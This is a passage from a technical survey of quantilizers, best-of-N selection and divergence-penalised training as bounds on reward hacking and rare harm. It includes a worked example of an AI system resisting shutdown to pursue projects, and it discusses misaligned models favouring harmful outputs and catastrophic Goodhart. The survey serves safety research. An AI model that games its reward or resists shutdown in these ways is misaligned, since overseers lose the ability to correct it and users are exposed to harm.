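Choosing q by trial is dangerous because you can't tell from the score when q has left the range. Demski and Garrabrant describe the fraction as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, lowering q from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ raises the share of exploits from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and also raises the average score.

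An alternative is to choose at random among outputs whose scores are within, say, 5% of the highest possible score. This excludes mediocre outputs but gives up the ratio cap. If only exploits score that close to the maximum, the system always returns an exploit. The alternative is more promising when the developer can limit the maximum reward to a level that many safe outputs reach. For example, a robot that already has suitable steel and tools within reach could get the maximum reward for making one paperclip and nothing extra for making more.

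### Many decisions in a row

When a quantilizer chooses each action in a sequence separately, the ratio caps for the individual steps multiply together. With q = 0.1, each step can make a particular action ten times more likely, so ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times more likely. If a harmful sequence has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy, its probability can rise to 1%. A quantilizer that ranks whole ten-step plans and picks at random from the best tenth could raise that probability only to one in a hundred billion.

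A two-step game illustrates the gain and risk of quantilizing each step separately. The player picks a number between 0 and 1 at each step and scores the sum, and the reference policy picks both numbers uniformly at random. With q = 12.5%, separate quantilizers pick both numbers at random above 0.875 and score 1.875 on average. A joint quantilizer picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and averages 1.67. If the harmful pairs are those with both numbers above 0.875, they are eight times likelier under the joint quantilizer than under the reference policy, and 64 times likelier under the separate ones. A joint quantilizer allowed to make outcomes up to 64 times likelier would average 1.88, so separate choices score slightly less under the same cap.

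The growth is much smaller when harms arise separately and only add up. If earlier choices do not affect later situations, separate quantilizers with q = 0.1 raise the expected number of harmful steps at most tenfold, however many steps there are.

It can be hard to tell which case applies. Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy makes either choice equally likely. No rule can more than double the probability of a single trade. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program after a million minutes, a malicious system could write any program through its trades. A quantilizer that ranks each trade only by its profit would not be selecting for such a program. Still, the fact that each decision looks harmless is not enough to assume that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate decisions.

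For language models, the cap should therefore apply to complete outputs. If a model quantilized every token with q = 0.5, the per-token factors of 2 could multiply to about 10³⁰¹ over an output of 1,000 tokens. Dividing a total cap among the steps leaves little room for selection at each one. To keep the overall factor at 10 over ten steps, q would have to be about 0.79 at each step, so each choice could exclude only about the worst fifth of the base distribution.

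### Quantilal control

*Quantilal control* extends the method to a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown non-negative penalty. The central assumption is that penalties depend on individual states and add up over time, with later penalties discounted at the same rate as later rewards. This corresponds to assuming that the penalties of separate decisions are independent.

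Let d_P(s) be the discounted share of time that the reference policy spends in state s, and d_Q(s) the share for the agent's policy. If the average penalty under the reference policy is at most η, the agent can maximise its guaranteed value by choosing the policy with the highest

average reward − η·max d_Q(s)/d_P(s),

where the maximum runs over all states. The formula follows from the worst case, in which all the penalty sits in the state whose share has grown the most. For example, if the reference policy spends 1% of its time changing server settings, the agent spends 5%, and no other share grows as much, the average penalty can be at most 5η.

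The ratio cap now applies to time spent in states, so it does not multiply with every step. It also doesn't reduce to a simple rule such as choosing from the best tenth, because an agent cannot divide its time among states freely and may have to pass through some states to reach others.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that an exact solution can be computed in polynomial time when later rewards count for geometrically less. An earlier algorithm approximated the solution to any desired accuracy. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The guaranteed value comes from linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The resulting policy needs only the current state, as in ordinary optimal control, but it generally has to choose at random.

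The algorithm needs a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. For a language model, each state would have to include all the text so far, which makes the list far too long to use. The same problem arises when harm comes from a combination of actions. If a hundred minor weaknesses together expose a network, the state must record which ones the agent has already introduced, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations. Quantilal control therefore avoids compounding only when the relevant history can be captured in a manageable number of states.

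*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes a different approach to a related problem, in which the reward signal may be corrupted. Its quantilising agent uses a reward threshold that the designer sets in advance, and the paper leaves open how an agent could adapt the threshold while it learns. Carey describes the setting as ergodic, which means roughly that the agent can always return to any state, so the setting excludes catastrophes that cannot be undone.

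### Experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on *specification gaming*, where an agent scores well on the reward it receives (the proxy reward) but does badly at what its designer wanted. The experiments used three simulated tasks and recordings of people performing them. For each task, Carey ranked the recorded attempts by proxy reward and trained small neural networks to imitate only the top fraction q. Carey compared these with a network that imitated all the attempts and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy reward. The reported results cover q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each.

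| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Recorded attempts | Quantilizer compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | More than 3,700 | Much better at q = 0.01, little gain at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

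The maximising agents gamed all three tasks. In Mountain Car, the agent stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot leaned forward until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximisers in every task.

According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but imitating all the demonstrations worked better in two of the three tasks. The theory also failed to predict which task would benefit. Only Video Pinball satisfied the assumption that the hidden part of the reward is never positive, yet the clearest gain came in Hopper. People who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to do better at the real task, so choosing demonstrations by lean also picked out better ones.

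Small samples may have contributed to the weak results, because the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. Carey also notes that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer in the theorems. It can generalise to actions that never appeared in the recordings, so the cap of 1/q does not strictly apply to it. The experiments measured average performance and were far too small to test a bound on one-in-a-million events. They are evidence that, in small networks from 2019, mild selection can avoid some obvious gaming.

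Carey mentions that Mishra and colleagues independently developed the same method in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted score tends to pick one whose score the model has overestimated, and choosing at random among several good plans reduces that risk.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a related method, *soft best-of-N*, which draws N candidates and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Always returning the top-scoring candidate eventually lowered the true reward as N grew. Soft best-of-N with a suitable setting reached the peak true reward without the later decline. This supports hedging against an unreliable score, but the benefit depends on choosing the right setting, and the experiments measured average reward, not rare harm.

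*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft selection to models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each decision. It found that the selector increasingly chooses actions with overestimated scores as the number of candidates grows. The ratio cap for soft selection depends on how much probability one candidate can receive. If no candidate can receive more than 10%, the cap with 75 candidates is 7.5. If the top candidate can receive nearly all the probability, the cap is close to 75 and the randomness adds almost no worst-case protection.

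GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for agents that act over long periods, but choosing at random among the ten best of 1,000 programs requires only sampling and scoring.

### Delegation and power-seeking

An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a second agent that maximises, because maximising is a very effective way to get such a result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if its reference policy would very rarely delegate to a maximiser, because the ratio cap also limits the probability of delegation. If the reference policy delegates to a maximiser once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten million.

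The cap depends on that base rate. A coding model's ordinary work may include programs that train other models or run powerful search algorithms. If one in 1,000 of the model's outputs amounts to delegation, the same quantilizer could delegate 10% of the time. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The cap limits how often it builds successors of a given kind, but not what they do afterwards.

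Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise a broader concern. They call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing its goals can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their simplest example, a Pac-Man player can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Three different values can be assigned to these three outcomes in six orders. Death is best in two of them and survival is best in four, because survival leaves more options. By the same kind of counting, most goals favour staying active and gaining resources. The result covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, so it does not require perfect maximisation.

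A quantilizer fits that description when its reference policy treats all outcomes equally. With three equally likely outcomes and q = 1/3, it always picks the best one, as a maximiser would. With q = 1/2, it picks the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second-best one-third of the time, so survival is still more likely than death in four of the six possible rankings of the outcomes.

An unequal reference policy can change the result. Suppose an AI system can accept being shut down, or resist in order to pursue one of two projects, and the reference policy accepts 98% of the time and chooses each project 1% of the time. With q = 1/2, the system resists at most 4% of the time, whatever values it assigns to the outcomes. With q = 0.01, one project is enough to fill the top fraction, so the system again resists under four of the six possible rankings of the three options. Quantilizing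 therefore limits power-seeking only while q is well above how often the reference policy already seeks power.

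## Best-of-N sampling and divergence penalties

Developers rarely use quantilizers in practice. To get high-scoring outputs from a language model, they usually sample several and keep the best, or train the model on the reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Best-of-N sampling satisfies a ratio cap as strict as a quantilizer's. Training with a divergence penalty also satisfies a ratio cap, but only under conditions that real training may not meet.

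### The best of N draws

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs independently from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Describe each output by its reward percentile u, the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below its score, and suppose for now that no two outputs tie and no single output has a noticeable probability. The percentiles of the N draws are then uniform between 0 and 1. The best draw falls below u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the returned percentile:

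N·u^(N−1).

The density of the percentile u is 1 everywhere under the reference policy and N·u^(N−1) after best-of-N selection. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u by N·u^(N−1), which is at most N.

Real outputs are discrete, so they have probabilities rather than densities. This changes the formula, but best-of-N still multiplies an output's probability by at most N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns output y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Here F(y) is the probability that a reference draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. They differ by P(y), the reference probability of y. The slope of x^N is at most N between 0 and 1, so best-of-N returns y with probability at most N·P(y).

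The bound on harm needs even less. Best-of-N can return a harmful output only if it has drawn one, so

Q(B) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This limit holds for every reward, even when a misaligned model picks among the N draws by its own standard. A reward that ranks every harmful output above every harmless one reaches the limit. Attackers deliberately select for harmful outputs, and Beirami and colleagues mention work that uses best-of-N to get past a model's safety training.

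The cap holds only if the draws are independent samples from the reference policy. It doesn't cover a search that revises its earlier candidates, because the later candidates come from a different distribution. Selecting block by block also weakens the cap. Beirami and colleagues discuss a variant that chooses the best of several continuations for each block and generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with about a tenth as many candidates. But the factors for the blocks multiply, so choosing among 10 candidates for each of 20 blocks gives a cap of 10²⁰.

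### Best-of-N and a quantilizer under the same cap

A quantilizer with q = 1/N also multiplies any output's probability by at most N, but its average score is slightly higher than that of best-of-N. Its mean quantile is 1 − 1/(2N), compared with N/(N + 1) for best-of-N. For N = 100, these are the 99.5th and 99.0th percentiles. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything in the top 1% by 100, while best-of-100 applies nearly that factor only to the very best outputs. Its factor is 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. About 37% of the time, best-of-100 returns an output from outside the top 1%.

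Picking at random from the best 10 of 1,000 draws, instead of taking the best of 100, raises the mean percentile from 99.0 to 99.45 and keeps the cap at 100, but it takes ten times as many draws. It may also cause more harm. If the harmful outputs are spread evenly over the top 1%, the quantilizer makes them 100 times as frequent and best-of-100 makes them 63 times as frequent. Both methods have the same worst case, which occurs when harmful outputs score highest.

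### Nine nats with a strong cap

The KL divergence of best-of-N is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over returned outputs. Under that distribution log u averages −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which papers often state as exact, is only an upper bound when the same output can appear more than once among the draws. For example, if the reference policy produces only two outputs with equal probability, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

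At N = 22,026, the formula gives a KL divergence of 9.0 nats. A developer who knew only that number could bound the probability of a one-in-a-billion harm at 47%. The ratio cap of 22,026 gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 21,000 times lower. The bounds differ this much because best-of-N spreads its departure from the reference policy fairly evenly. Its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.3 nats, by a formula from Zhang and colleagues, and the log of its cap is 10.0, so all three measures agree to within one nat. For the fair-coin policy, which causes a catastrophe half the time, the same measures are 9.67, 19.3 and 20.0 nats.

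Researchers commonly compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL divergence. The plot indicates how much of the reference model's ordinary behaviour each method preserves, but it can't rank the methods by their risk of rare harm, because two policies with the same KL divergence can differ in that risk by a factor of thousands.

### The optimum of KL-penalised training

KL-penalised training looks for the policy Q with the highest value of

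E_Q[U] − β·KL(Q‖P),

where U is the proxy reward and β is the price of one nat. To find the optimum, define Z = E_P[exp(U/β)] and

Q*(y) = P(y)·exp(U(y)/β)/Z.

Solving this for P and substituting it into the objective gives

β·log Z − β·KL(Q‖Q*).

The first term doesn't depend on Q. The second is never positive and is zero only when Q equals Q*, so Q* is the optimum. Q* reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward.

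If the rewards lie within a range of width R, exp(U/β) is at most exp(R/β) times its lowest possible value. Z is at least that lowest value, so the ratio is at most exp(R/β). With test scores between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 gives a cap of about 22,026. Halving β squares the cap, to about 485 million.

The cap is often much lower than this. If a share m of the reference policy's outputs receive the top reward, Z is at least m times the largest value of exp(U/β), so no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/m. For example, if one in ten of the reference policy's programs passes every test, the optimal policy makes no program more than ten times as likely, however small β is.

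Q* multiplies the reference probabilities of outputs with equal reward by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change from those under the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy writes a million sound programs for every vulnerable one with equal reward, Q* writes them in the same ratio.

These results require a fixed β and a bounded reward. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, and that rewards in a standard RLHF set-up are unbounded. Adjusting β can remove the protection. Suppose harmful outputs score 1, all others score 0 and the base rate is 10⁻⁹. With β fixed at 0.1, the optimal policy produces about two harmful outputs in 100,000, and its KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats. A controller with a target of 9.67 nats would keep lowering β to about 0.048, where the optimum is the fair-coin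 policy and half of all outputs are harmful.

### Why a trained network may end up elsewhere

The rewritten objective also shows that a policy can score close to the optimum and still be harmful far more often than the optimal policy. If a policy's value is below the maximum by some amount, its KL divergence from Q* is that amount divided by β. Suppose every program passes, so that Q* is the reference policy, and the base rate of harm is 10⁻⁹. A policy that is harmful 1% of the time can have a KL divergence from Q* of about 0.15 nats. With β = 0.1, its value is then 0.015 below the maximum, on an objective where a perfect test score is worth 1. A training run could stop that close to the optimum with harm ten million times more frequent than at the optimum.

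Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradient methods, which repeatedly raise the probability of outputs that score above the current average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified version with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. Each output has a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the output's probability. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, the logit of output y changes at the rate

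Q(y)·(U(y) − E_Q[U]).

When two outputs have the same above-average reward, training can therefore raise the odds of the likelier one relative to the other. If one starts with a probability of 10% and the other with 1%, the logit of the first initially rises ten times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay near outputs of mediocre reward for an arbitrarily long time when these start out more likely than the best ones.

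In a neural network, outputs share features, so an update on one output also changes the probabilities of similar outputs. Training on common programs may therefore make a vulnerable program more or less likely, even if that program is too rare to appear in any training sample. The penalty can't reliably correct this, because developers estimate it from samples that don't contain the rare program. The best-of-N cap holds each time an output is selected, whereas the cap of exp(R/β) applies to an optimum that training may never reach.

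### Catastrophic Goodhart

For some rewards the optimum doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and consider errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that the upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. If U inherits such a tail, E_P[exp(U/β)] is infinite for every β, so the formula for Q* doesn't define a distribution.

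Their first theorem states that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are distributions with arbitrarily small KL divergence from it and arbitrarily large means. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. Values above t are worth at least t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t)·log(1/P(X > t)).

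For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is x⁻³ for x above 1. Errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises that probability to one in 10,000 increases the average proxy reward by about 150 and the divergence by only 0.003 nats. If the chance of an error above x were e^−x instead, raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 10,000 would increase the average by about 100 and the divergence by about 100 nats.

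Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true value V is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero can raise the average of V by only a vanishing amount. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than under the reference policy, a failure they call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

Catastrophic Goodhart means losing the benefit that optimisation was supposed to bring, which is different from causing harm. In the example, the extreme outputs could be gibberish that a faulty reward model overrates, in which case users would get the reference policy with occasional nonsense. They could also be vulnerable programs, whose frequency would have risen from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000. The theorem applies equally to both. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart but not harm, because harmful outputs can become more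 frequent even if they score only slightly higher than the rest.

#### How likely the effect is

The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must find them, because other policies also score well and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. But they expect problems when developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value, because making a few extreme errors larger then raises the proxy reward without increasing the divergence. Optimisation may therefore sacrifice ordinary quality to raise the reward this way.

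They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2-chat. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, with one ambiguous case on random tokens. Their search for high-scoring sequences, mentioned earlier, found nothing extreme. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These were small and medium-sized models from 2024 or earlier, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so later or more heavily attacked reward models may behave differently.

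Optimisation may fail to raise true value even when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that KL-penalised optimisation can raise true value without limit if true value is light-tailed and has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. This can fail without independence. In their counterexample, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only for mediocre outputs. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

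The problem isn't confined to KL. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about the tails, and with independent errors, conditioning on a proxy reward above a threshold brings the average true value back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. This amounts to a quantilizer with q shrinking towards zero. Its ratio cap still limits harm at each q, but the benefit disappears as q shrinks.

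### Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues replace the KL limit in RLHF with a limit on Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1. Unless the limit is loose enough to put all probability on the top-scoring outputs, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to

(U(y) − t)^(1/(α−1))

when its reward exceeds a threshold t, and drops it otherwise. At order 2 the multiplier grows linearly with reward above the threshold. Under KL it grows exponentially. As α increases the exponent approaches zero, so every output above the threshold gets the same multiplier and the policy approaches a quantilizer.

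Their main theorem for RLHF limits how far the proxy reward can rise. It assumes that the chance of a reward more than x away from its mean falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant, for some scale K. Smaller values of θ mean heavier tails, and tails with θ below 1 are heavy in Kwa and colleagues' sense. If the Rényi divergence is at most D, the average proxy reward can rise by at most a constant multiple of

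(D + a constant)^(1/θ),

plus another constant. Under KL no such limit exists when θ is below 1.

The power-law example above has an even heavier tail than the theorem allows, but a simpler argument covers it at order 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most √(χ²·variance), where the variance is that of the error under the reference policy, 0.75 in this example. A Rényi limit of 0.003 nats at order 2 therefore keeps the rise below 0.05, whereas the same limit on KL allowed a rise of 150.

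For best-of-N, Zhang and colleagues show that the Rényi divergence is at most log N at every order, so the proxy reward can grow only about as fast as (log N)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-N doesn't suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart. This conclusion is about how much the proxy reward grows, but even a modest increase can come entirely from error, as it does in Kwa and colleagues' conditioning result when the threshold becomes very high.

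#### Experiments with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on scores from a small reward model and evaluated its outputs with a stronger reward model, whose scores stood in for true value. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but turns a score of 3 into 6,561 at the eighth power. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed as training moved the policy further from the reference policy. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they typically rose and levelled off.

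In a second experiment, the heavy tails arose from an attack. The policy's token IDs went directly into a reward model with a different vocabulary, so nonsense could earn very high scores. With a KL penalty, the targeted reward kept rising while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both rose and gradually stabilised.

These results support the theory, with two reservations. The experiments used β = 1 for every order, and a higher-order divergence is at least as large as KL for a given policy, so some of the stability may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape. The evaluations also measured average scores on small samples, including 128 held-out prompts in the first experiment, so they provide no direct evidence about rare harm.

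### Chi-squared penalties and correlated rewards

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in familiar behaviour. So they assume a positive correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward is lower than under that policy.

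Their central bound has a short derivation. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder W, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Cauchy–Schwarz limits the average of W under any policy to √χ², where χ² is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Rearranging gives

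true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ,

with gains in standard deviations. For example, with ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true reward must have risen by at least one standard deviation. If χ² were 16 with the same proxy gain, the guarantee would be −0.5, and the true reward might have fallen.

The bound suggests maximising the proxy minus λ·√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). Developers need some measurements of true reward to estimate ρ, but only for the reference policy's outputs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a 2026 follow-up, builds on the same objective.

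This guarantee covers average true reward and handles rare catastrophes badly. Suppose one program in a million does damage worth a million units, ordinary programs vary in value by one unit, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with ordinary value but does not measure the damage. The rare damage alone gives the true reward a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the correlation falls to about 0.001 and the bound becomes useless. If the developer leaves the damage out of the true reward, the correlation returns to 0.9, but the guarantee no longer covers catastrophes. The separate change-of-measure bound for χ² still limits the probability of harm.

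#### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on the agent's *action distribution*, its choices in each state, with penalties on *occupancy*, the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but in longer tasks a small change in action can lead to very different states. The table gives median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

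| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
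| Chat model (RLHF) | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | as for actions | as for actions |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference policy. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely. All of the penalties prevented collapses this large. In all four environments other than the chat model, switching from a KL penalty on actions to one on occupancy helped more than switching to a chi-squared penalty on actions. For the chat model, the gap between KL and chi-squared was 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Each penalty's results are for the strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer without access to the true reward couldn't have chosen the strength this way.

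#### Chi-squared selection without training

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same kind of penalty when selecting outputs. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error ε² on outputs from the reference policy. Best-of-N can make any output up to N times likelier, so the mean squared error on the outputs it returns can be as high as N·ε², and the typical error can reach √N·ε. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, where the score may be meaningless. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss grows at about this rate.

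The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm sets the number of draws and the strength of the penalty, β, separately. It first draws N outputs and uses their scores to estimate a threshold t. It then draws new outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score U(y) exceeds t, and returns the first one accepted. The target distribution multiplies an output's probability by (U(y) − t)/β if its score is above the threshold and by zero if it is below.

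For rewards between 0 and R, this multiplier is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11, compared with 22,026 for the KL-penalised optimum at the same β. The two settings give different rewards, so these caps don't show how much safer chi-squared selection is at equal performance. The chi-squared cap grows only linearly with 1/β, so a modest change in β can't enlarge it exponentially. The sampler only approximates its target distribution, but it always returns one of at most N + 1 fresh draws, so a cap of N + 1 also holds exactly.

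Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough for a given β, drawing more samples can't raise the loss above a fixed bound. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy stayed essentially stable.

### Pessimism about individual scores

A distributional penalty treats all departures from the reference policy alike, including those towards better answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative and lower the scores of individual outputs instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. Its prediction error on a new response serves as a measure of how unfamiliar that response is. Best-of-N then selects by

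proxy reward − λ·prediction error.

This method applies pessimism to the reward. It assumes that the reward model is most reliable on familiar responses and that the predictor can recognise them.

Yu and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 candidates per problem, training the predictor only on GSM8K responses. At N = 512, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
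|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two benchmarks outside the predictor's training data, choosing the response it scored as most familiar worked better than giving any weight to the reward model's score, so much of the improvement reflects how poor the reward model was. A stronger penalty also helped on GSM8K, where raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy at N = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%. Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalised method has an advantage over ordinary best-of-N, but in a simplified setting with linear rewards.

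The worst-case bound on the probability of harm remains 1 − (1 − p)^N, because the method still picks one of N draws. The penalty lowers the actual probability if harmful outputs are unusual under the predictor. But a program with a missing security check may be more typical than a safer program with uncommon checks, in which case the penalty would favour the vulnerable one.

### Benign reward errors

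Some reward errors don't make outputs worse. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on policy gradient training and find two benign kinds. In one, an output's mistaken reward is below the policy's initial average. Training then generally lowers the output's probability, so the exact size of the error matters little. This assumes that the output shares few features with highly rewarded ones and isn't one of the best outputs, which the error would suppress.

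The other benign kind concerns outputs that are very unlikely at the start. Shang and colleagues compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward, when the two differ only on a set of outputs with initial probability p. For rewards between −1 and 1, their result implies that after training time T the two policies differ in total variation by at most

p·exp(10·B²·T),

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. With B = 1 and T = 1 the multiplier is 22,026. At T = 2 it is 485 million. The error is harmless early in training, and the guarantee expires exponentially fast. Time here is a mathematical quantity that depends on the learning rate, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of training steps.

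What counts as benign also depends on the stakes. A difference of one in 1,000 between the two policies barely affects average reward, but it is a thousand times too large if the harm probability must stay below one in a million. To keep the difference below one in a million at T = 1, the mistaken outputs must start with a probability below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

A reward error that scores a mediocre output too low can speed up training, because the policy no longer stalls around that output. Shang and colleagues infer from this that rewarding partly correct answers in coding and mathematics can slow progress if the model initially produces them much more often than fully correct ones.

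Different optimisers are sensitive to different errors. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of outputs, so it is unaffected by distortions that preserve that ranking, including the power transformation that caused the collapse under a KL penalty in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A very rare overrated output hardly matters for light selection or a short training run, but best-of-N can select it most of the time once N reaches one over its base rate.

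### When the reward is blind to harm

When the reward is blind to harm, best-of-N with random tie-breaking keeps the share of harmful outputs at each reward level unchanged. The exact optima under KL, Rényi and chi-squared penalties do the same, because they multiply each output's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If every program passes every test, all programs get the same reward, so all of these methods reproduce the reference policy and the probability of harm stays at p.

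The methods differ once something other than the reward influences the choice. If a misaligned model breaks the ties in best-of-N, the harm probability can rise as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N. A pessimistic score breaks ties by familiarity, so the harm probability can be anywhere from almost zero to the same limit.

In penalised training, a misaligned network that favours harmful programs among equally rewarded ones loses no proxy reward, so only the divergence penalty lowers its score. With a base rate of 10⁻⁹ and β = 0.1, being harmful 1% of the time incurs a KL penalty of 0.015, as above. The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about 100,000, so an order-2 Rényi penalty with the same β would be about 1.15, more than the whole range of test scores. If the training process actually measures and enforces that penalty, no gain in test score can make up for it. If the penalty is estimated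 only from samples, the estimate may be too low, because the large ratios appear in only one output in a hundred, and clipping them, as many developers do for KL, removes most of the penalty.

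## Reference policies learned from data

For a language model, the reference policy is usually another model trained to predict text written by people. An optimiser held close to this imitator by a ratio cap or a divergence penalty may still cause a catastrophe that those people would practically never cause. This is because the imitator has to give some probability to actions that were not in its training data, and the optimiser can search for those actions.

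### An action the demonstrator never takes

The *demonstrator* is the person, group or policy that the model imitates. Suppose a company's engineers never write a program that switches off its own access controls, and a model trained on their work writes one with probability 10⁻⁴ but otherwise matches them perfectly. The KL divergence of the engineers from the model is only 0.0001 nats, so the model is an excellent copy by the usual standard for imitation.

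Suppose this program earns the highest reward and an optimiser writes it every time. The optimiser's KL divergence from the model is log(10⁴), or 9.2 nats, which is within a budget of 10. Its divergence from the engineers is infinite, because they never write this program.

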